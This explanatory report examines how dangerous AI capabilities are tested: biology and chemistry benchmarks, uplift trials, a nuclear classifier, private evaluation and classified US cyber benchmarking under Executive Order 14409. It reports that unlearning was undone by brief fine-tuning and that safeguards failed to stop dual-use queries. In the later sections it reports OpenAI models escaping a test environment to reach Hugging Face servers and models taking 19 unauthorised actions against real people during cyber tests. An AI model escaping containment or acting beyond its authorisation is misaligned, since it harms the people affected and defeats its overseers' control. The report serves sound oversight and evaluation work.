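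Publishing WMDP let anyone try an idea and compare scores, as in speech research. The WMDP paper used the test to develop a method of "unlearning", which tries to remove selected knowledge from a finished model. On Zephyr, a small open model, the method cut the biology score from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell by only a point. Researchers led by Jakub Łucki at ETH Zurich then recovered most of the lost ability by fine-tuning an unlearned model on ten unrelated examples. They could expose the weakness because the questions, the method and the model were all public.

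Outsiders can check any WMDP score but not how well it predicts dangerous knowledge, because WMDP's creators left out the dangerous questions. A model might no longer be able to answer textbook questions but still supply the critical steps, or the reverse. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, named WMDP in its 2024 advice to NIST on testing chemical and biological models, and warned in the same document that people easily overinterpret a model's success at a particular task.

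Publishing the questions also shortened the test's useful life. Developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and GPT-4 already answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which left little room to measure better models. The same risk applies to other open tests from that period, such as *ChemSafetyBench* (2024).

### The Virology Capabilities Test: expert questions with restricted access

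The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, comes closer to testing practical knowledge. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and others. Its 322 questions describe problems that virologists face in the laboratory, often with a photograph or diagram, and its creators chose problems whose solutions are hard to find online. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model must select all the correct ones and no others. With five statements, someone tossing a coin for each would get the question right only 3% of the time.

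Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. OpenAI has released several stronger generations since o3, so frontier models at the end of 2026 would almost certainly score higher.

The creators did not publish the questions, but they let selected developers and researchers use them. Several companies have therefore been able to report scores on the same test, which is better than each company writing its own. The wider public can't examine the questions, and this matters more than usual because the experts scored only 22%. That score could mean that the questions are very hard, or that some are unclear or have the wrong answers. If the test were open, other virologists would argue about individual questions until they had settled which explanation was right.

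There are also few people with both the expertise and the access to build or examine such material, so the same person may understandably work on several tests. Nathaniel Li, for example, worked on WMDP, the virology test and a major uplift trial. But a shared mistake about what makes biology dangerous could affect all three, and few independent specialists are in a position to notice it.

### Uplift trials with novices

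Neither WMDP nor the virology test shows what a person could do with a model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should ask how much risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has. Measuring this requires a comparison in which researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both groups internet access but only one a language model, and set them the same tasks.

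NIST has not settled on a method for such trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, and the public can comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.

Trials so far have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. As with DualChem, the models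 often did better alone than the people they were helping.

In a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals, the effect almost disappeared. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic material. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with only the internet.

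With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p* and *q*:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference to the few who came close. A government worried about rare but catastrophic misuse cares most about those few.

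*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes the result to bad advice from the models. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found in transcripts of the participants' conversations that the models had often been wrong, including about which materials and methods to use. A common explanation had been that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and can't get from text. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is probably not proof of a lasting barrier. Better advice might still not have been enough for someone with poor manual skills, and only another trial could settle that.

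The reanalysis was possible because SecureBio and RAND could read the transcripts, which aren't public because some might contain useful instructions. This is an encouraging partial repair, since a second team with access to restricted material changed the interpretation of a trial without repeating it or publishing anything dangerous.

Repeating a trial exactly is much harder. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and the comparison group changes too, because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people with experience of these trials and found problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and records of the exact version of everything a trial used. NIST could do a good job of keeping a restricted library of tasks. Evaluators could then give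 the same task to new volunteers with each generation of models, as NIST did with its "progress" sets in translation. The trials would still take months and test few people, most of them novices, even though an expert who lacks only one step may be more dangerous with an AI model than a novice who lacks 20.

### Nuclear weapons: knowledge the developer may not have

Knowledge of nuclear weapons is especially difficult to test because US law treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists. An AI company therefore can't simply hire experts to write realistic questions and answers. Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began testing Claude models in a classified setting in 2024.

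In August 2025 Anthropic described a safeguard that came out of this work, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that staff without security clearances could read, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. In a test on more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

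Even if a small test produces no false alarms, there may still be many in use. If, say, 200 of the prompts were harmless, the method applied earlier to TrojAI shows that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1.8%, or 18,000 in every million harmless conversations. Anthropic found more false alarms in real conversations than in the artificial ones, including when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news.

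The partnership gave Anthropic knowledge it could not have obtained by itself. But outsiders have to take almost everything on trust, because they can't see the warning signs, the prompts or what the agency learned in its classified tests. They also can't tell whether prompts written with the agency's list in mind resemble those of a real weapons programme, which would presumably try to avoid the signs on such a list. An independent team of cleared experts could check this by writing its own prompts without seeing the list.

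### Hasn't NIST always hidden its tests?

This secrecy may not seem new, since NIST also kept GALE's documents and TrojAI's test models from the teams. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a programme NIST launched in July 2026 also grades models on data the agency keeps to itself. Fenkell gave the traditional reason for withholding DualChem's questions, telling FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely available tests, so a government needs questions they have never seen.

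The objection is partly right about DualChem. If overfitting were the only concern, Scale could publish a few hundred similar questions for practice, keep the rest private, and release everything once it had written a new set. NIST's older tests worked that way because only the test items were secret, and only while the test was in use.

The difficulty begins when material other than the test items is hazardous. TrojAI's teams learned to find trojans by practising on thousands of public models with the answers attached. A team that wants to make a model forget how to produce a dangerous chemical needs examples of what the model should forget. If those examples are dangerous, the sponsor can give them only to a few trusted teams. Outsiders like those who entered DARPA's tests without a contract, and sometimes earned one by doing well, would have nothing to practise on.

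Hazardous answers also make it impossible to contest a grade publicly. The answer to a good troubleshooting question is often a working instruction, so the evaluator can't publicly explain why a model got it wrong, and a chemist who disagrees with the answer key can't say so in a journal. Errors that hundreds of readers would catch in an open test may survive for years.

Even a list of topics can be sensitive, since an attacker could use a detailed list of the government's worries to decide where to look. Scale has named only broad areas, such as synthesis and purification. That is prudent, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the 600 questions cover the most dangerous parts of chemistry or just the parts that were easiest to write about.

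Finally, the score itself may be hazardous. If one model is far better than the others at a dangerous task, criminals can use a published ranking to choose it. Scale evidently thought this risk acceptable for an average over hundreds of ambiguous questions. The US government was stricter in 2026, when it classified some cyber tests. If the score is secret as well as the test, a sponsor can still use it to make decisions, but can't use it to show the public that the money or the safeguards achieved anything. DARPA wanted common tests mainly to provide that kind of evidence.

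NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in early 2026 that is meant to make tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. A secret test of dangerous knowledge can be valid without being transparent or reproducible. If a second laboratory repeated the test, as cleared experts could do for classified work, it would catch mistakes in the scoring, but it would have to write some questions of its own to catch mistakes in the original ones.

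### Private evaluation and the OpenMined agreement

Developers also have secrets to protect. A developer's most valuable property is usually the weights of its best model, and it won't readily give them to an outsider. In TrojAI, the teams gave NIST their software and NIST ran it on an isolated machine. If frontier developers refuse to hand over their models, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them and train on them.

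Private evaluation is an attempt to protect both sides. The evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. One way to do it uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The steps are roughly these:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may release.
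2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed digital fingerprint of it, so that both sides can confirm it is the version they approved.
3. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, each in encrypted form.
4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the model on the questions and releases only the agreed result.

On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research privacy-preserving evaluation. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on other people's data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the work will cover cases in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. The partners will use OpenMined's PySyft software. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains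 that PySyft lets researchers analyse information without seeing it or obtaining a copy.

The agreement commits the two organisations to research but does not require any developer to take part. The only uses NIST names are measuring how AI affects workforces and productivity, which are much less sensitive subjects than chemistry or virology. They may be a sensible place to start, since a leak would do little harm.

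Even a perfect enclave reveals something through its results. A test of 600 questions has 601 possible scores, from 0 to 600, so a single score contains at most about 9.2 bits (log₂ 601). If the developer also learns whether each answer was right, it receives up to 600 bits. By submitting many slightly altered models, it could work out which topics are on the test. An evaluator can limit this by reporting rounded scores and restricting the number of runs, much as TrojAI made teams wait between submissions.

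Those limits make failures harder to fix, because a developer that receives only a rounded score knows that its model gave dangerous help but not what kind. The evaluator could describe the failures in general terms, or show a few to developer staff with the right clearances. Another risk is that the developer submits a safer model than the one it sells. The enclave can produce a fingerprint of the weights, but someone still has to confirm that customers are using the same weights with the same filters.

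Private evaluation alone does not help outsiders judge the questions. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Before the test, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, mixed with random data so that nobody can guess the contents. A cleared reviewer who later sees the full set could then confirm that the evaluator did not change the questions after seeing the results. A second team could also send its own questions to the same enclave. If both teams reached the same verdict, outsiders would have some reason to believe it without seeing either set.

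## Executive Order 14409: frontier testing becomes classified

Scale withheld DualChem's questions but published average scores. The US government has imposed more secrecy on tests of hacking ability. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing three agencies to create a classified way of measuring what AI models can do in a cyberattack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the government asks to see those before release. A week later, officials had reportedly told CAISI, until then the government's main tester of frontier models, to stop publishing its findings.

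### What CAISI published before the order

One of CAISI's last evaluations before the order shows how much outsiders could then check. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had made public. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model was closer in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

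The centre tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five subjects. It committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine used tasks that were not public. The centre also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to make sure it was running the model correctly.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method assumes that:

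chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reported ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

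Readers could also find weaknesses in the method. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, even though its cybersecurity score came from a single benchmark of 285 hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on that benchmark and V4 Pro scored 32%, a figure CAISI estimated from only some of the puzzles. The government was still publishing hacking scores for leading American models a month before the order.

Even so, CAISI published only a small part of its work. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which dated from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the centre had by then completed more than 40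 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. But NIST's early-June list of the centre's publications includes only a handful of evaluations.

The developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. The order therefore extended secrecy that already covered most of CAISI's work with American companies.

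### From the order to the withheld framework

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

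The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but an Associated Press investigation five months later (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. News of at least one later test, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, still became public, and in October the centre and the NSA (2026) issued joint advice on how organisations should handle AI security incidents.

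On 12 June the Commerce Department used a much stronger power than any in the order. Its export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Nobody had used that legal authority to control access to an AI model before, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit for government records. The government first let unnamed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

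CAISI had no stable leadership during these months. In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head while continuing to run NIST.

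The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not release it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told reporters that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

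Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went through the document at a meeting the next day (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some of its contents soon leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covered only closed models, whose weights are private, and only if they were state of the art and posed a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework seems to have left out models with public weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding them.

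### The lawsuit and the move towards the White House

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the text of the procedure, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response ran to 132 pages and revealed very little.

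After the group narrowed its request, the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 matching records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which by law protects only classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the framework afterwards. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter.

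CAISI was meanwhile moving closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being near the president might bring it more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

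Cairncross then lost his post, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was to run the office while Cairncross's nominated successor awaited Senate confirmation, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 November in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. If the arrangement Reuters described is still in place, some of CAISI's senior staff now answer partly to the head of the US intelligence agencies.

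In the newest account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

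### What Section 3 changes

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They must share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In GALE, DARPA chose its metric openly, and NIST published a study of how much human editors disagreed when applying it. Outsiders can't study a classified metric this way, or find out whether anyone has.

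Under the order, the NSA director determines what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting other officials, and so makes the final decision on both the standard and how it is applied. In GALE, DARPA set the targets but NIST calculated the scores, so DARPA could not decide by itself whether a team had reached 75%.

This matters most for models near the threshold. Suppose a model had to solve 60 of 100 tasks to be covered. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average would still reach 60 about 18% of the time by luck, and one that solves 65% would fall short about 12% of the time. Someone has to decide whether to accept a close result or repeat the test. An official who also controls the threshold could move it instead without anyone outside knowing.

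Developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. The 30-day limit is much shorter than the three months that GALE's teams waited for a decision, but here the wait delays a finished product. Nolan reports that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. That makes it more likely that the government tests the version customers will use, but it leaves little time to fix problems.

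The review also comes too late to prevent harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test just before release would not have prevented that. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, but not in the months before it.

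The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. DARPA's teams took its tests because DARPA was paying them. The NSA isn't paying developers to build their models, so the government needs another way to get them to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers refuse or the criteria are too narrow. But after the June export controls, developers had good reason to think that refusing might hurt them. If the NSA has since rejected models, as VandeHei reports, the voluntary review can work much like a licence, but without the published rules that companies would normally expect from a licensing system.

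Section 3 gives NIST only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The order lists it among those to consult on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but not on which models are covered. CAISI may still do much of the technical work, since developers were reporting to it as well as to the NSA, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not clearly assign that work to anyone. NIST's position in GALE depended not only on its technical skill but also on the fact that it ran the test, published the results and had no use of its own for the software. The order doesn't give that combination of roles to anyone.

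### Four kinds of secrecy

An evaluation's sponsor may be a secretive agency, and its test data, passing threshold or result may be secret. Some of these kinds of secrecy do much more damage than others. The table compares the order with two earlier tests.

| What may be secret | TrojAI | CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's purposes | Partly: IARPA serves intelligence agencies, but announced its research goals | No | Partly: the order names the agencies, but not how they may use the models |
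| Test data | Only the models used for scoring | Two of nine benchmarks | Yes |
| Threshold | No | There was none | Yes |
| Result | No: NIST kept a public leaderboard | No | Yes, apart from what the agencies choose to share |

TrojAI shows that a secretive sponsor can run an open evaluation. Anyone could see what the test measured and how each team did, so IARPA did not have to explain which intelligence agency wanted a trojan detector or why.

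Secret test data are normal in NIST's work and are justified here, because a task may use a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed yet. Releasing such a task could be as hazardous as releasing the answers to some chemistry questions. The danger usually lessens once the maker has fixed the flaw and most users have installed the update. The government could then release the task, much as the Linguistic Data Consortium released GALE's documents. CAISI's benchmark of 285 puzzles shows that testers can also measure hacking ability without using live vulnerabilities.

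The advantage of a secret threshold is that it is harder to game. DARPA wanted teams to aim for its 75% target, but the NSA presumably doesn't want developers to adjust their models until they score just below the line. However, the order lets the agencies share assessments with developers, so the companies with the most to gain from gaming the threshold may learn where it is, while smaller competitors and the public do not. The government could avoid much of this problem by publishing a description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help, and keeping the exact tasks and scores secret.

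Keeping test results secret does the most harm. Hospitals and banks need to know what attackers can now do with AI to decide how urgently to replace old software, and researchers need to know which safeguards failed.

The case for secrecy also weakens with time. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about eight months, and DeepSeek publishes its weights. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the same abilities less than a year after the classified test. The gap may be longer for hacking than the average across all five subjects, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro did particularly badly on that benchmark. Still, the government could publish each result after a fixed delay, or once a comparable model is freely available, without helping attackers much.

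None of these reasons explains why the framework itself should be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works." This distinction is persuasive because deadlines, the right to appeal and the criteria for choosing trusted partners do not reveal how to attack a computer. Several groups also argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government.

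The government has better reason to withhold the partners' names. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists, and a public list might also show thieves where to look for an unreleased model. These concerns apply to the 28 of 30 records that are messages to developers about particular partners, but not to the seven-page framework.

### When the sponsor may want what it measures

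DARPA also wanted the ability that GALE measured, but it needed translation software that worked, so an inflated score would have hurt DARPA itself. Nobody was worried that the software might become too good. The NSA both protects and spies, so it has reasons to fear a model's hacking ability and to want it, since a model that could break into a power company could probably break into a foreign ministry as well.

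This gives the agency interests that NIST never had. A low threshold would bring it more models, and its deputy director has said that the NSA wants access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). For up to 30 days, it could have a model that no foreign government or outside company had. If the model found a flaw in widely used software, the agency would have to choose between having the flaw fixed and keeping it for its own operations. The wider government also wants these models. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff.

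There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused the tests. The order also offers some protection by calling for limits on how the government uses the models it receives and by creating a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, to get software flaws fixed. But the limits are supposed to be in the framework, and while that remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a developer's model for spying during the review.

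The encryption episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which of its two roles the NSA is acting in. A private way of breaking codes would be extremely valuable to an agency that intercepts foreign communications. Yet the NSA issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected, followed by guidelines for organisations that need to upgrade their encryption. It also worried that China might steal the work. This suggests the agency took its protective role seriously, but its request for a pause would make sense whether it wanted to protect communications or intercept them. Outsiders had the same difficulty with Dual_EC_DRBG, when they could not tell whether the NSA was giving advice or planting a back door.

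A conflict of interest would probably do more harm in the decisions surrounding the test than in the measurements. An agency that might use a model, or face an enemy using it, has good reason to find out what the model can do. It has more room to favour itself when it chooses the threshold, keeps a model for the full 30 days or decides what to tell the public. A simple precaution would be to give the testers access for testing only, and to make any agency that wants to use the model for its own work wait until the trusted partners have it. The government could publish that rule without revealing anything about the test.

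### What classification makes possible

The best argument for involving the NSA is that it knows more about cyberattacks than any other part of the government. NIST learned from Dual_EC how weak its position was when only the NSA had experts, and CAISI is a small centre with little money and no permanent director. In a classified setting, testers can also use government knowledge of foreign hackers' methods and of weaknesses in important American systems. A test built entirely from public puzzles might miss the attacks that matter most.

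Publication can also be dangerous. If an evaluator publishes a detailed report that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network, criminals learn which model to wait for and foreign spies learn which company's weights to steal. This argument for secrecy is weaker for a model already on sale, because attackers can try it themselves. Other evaluators have continued to publish. In August 2026, according to Nolan, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. American officials therefore can't keep all such findings secret by silencing CAISI, though they can keep the American public from hearing them from its own government.

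Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about many frontier models would become a target. A breach could expose several developers' secrets at once.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked that CAISI keep working with other agencies and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings helped other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

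Budd's letter objected to classifying results by default, not to all classification, and he has the better argument. Officials who must justify withholding each result will probably release those that pose little danger. If they must justify publishing instead, they will seldom take the risk, because people will blame them for a harmful disclosure but rarely notice a useful report that never appeared.

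### Outside assessors with security clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. To check the NSA's work without making it public, the article recommends that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run under long-term government contracts. The candidates include a MITRE security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

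These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The article also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give NIST a public role again. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

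TrojAI offers some evidence that the idea could work. The Software Engineering Institute tested detectors on weaker trojans and found differences between them that didn't show up in the official scores. A similar centre could vary the NSA's tasks slightly and check whether a model just below the threshold would then pass.

But an assessor also needs independence from the agencies it checks. All four candidates already work with the agencies whose judgement they would check, and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose among them. A centre that depends on these agencies for its next contract may hesitate to tell one of them that its threshold is arbitrary. Congress could reduce this pressure by funding the assessments separately and having the assessors report to its intelligence committees as well as to the Pentagon.

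The 30-day limit would also leave almost no time for a second team that began only after the NSA had finished, so both would have to test the model at the same time. The second team would need permission to publish whether it agreed with the NSA, or the public would have no more reason than before to trust the result.

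## The UK's simulated networks: tests overtaken within months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) kept publishing its tests of hacking ability after the US government classified its own, so outsiders can see how long AISI's tests stayed useful. AISI works much as NIST did in GALE, but in 2026 models improved faster than AISI could build harder tests.

### How a cyber range works

Many of AISI's tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many computers. To test models on attacks of that kind, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In the early ranges, the model started with a connection to the network, and AISI's experts had planted a fixed sequence of weaknesses, so that each successful step opened the way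 to the next.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this range along with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

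AISI scores a model by the number of steps it completes, averaged over several attempts. A model that gets stuck halfway still gets partial credit, so AISI could track progress long before any model reached the end. The score also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) AISI lets the model use. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker might use more.

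The early ranges left out much of what protects a real company. Nobody watched the network for intruders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also has the developers' misuse filters switched off to measure the most a model can do.

The first complete success came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

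By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Both versions were the same model at different stages of development, so a score can go out of date even without a new release.

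### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separately administered sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that looks for malicious activity on each computer, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

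AISI did not plant an attack route through this network. It gave each model a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It told each model to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research section, but not how to do so.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table adds the typical time and cost, which Zorz took from AISI's technical report.

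| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's computers cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, by the method applied earlier to TrojAI. This uncertainty hardly matters for a security test, since an attacker who fails once can spend another $168 to try again.

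The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its ranges before. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical", the top level of its scale for dangerous hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

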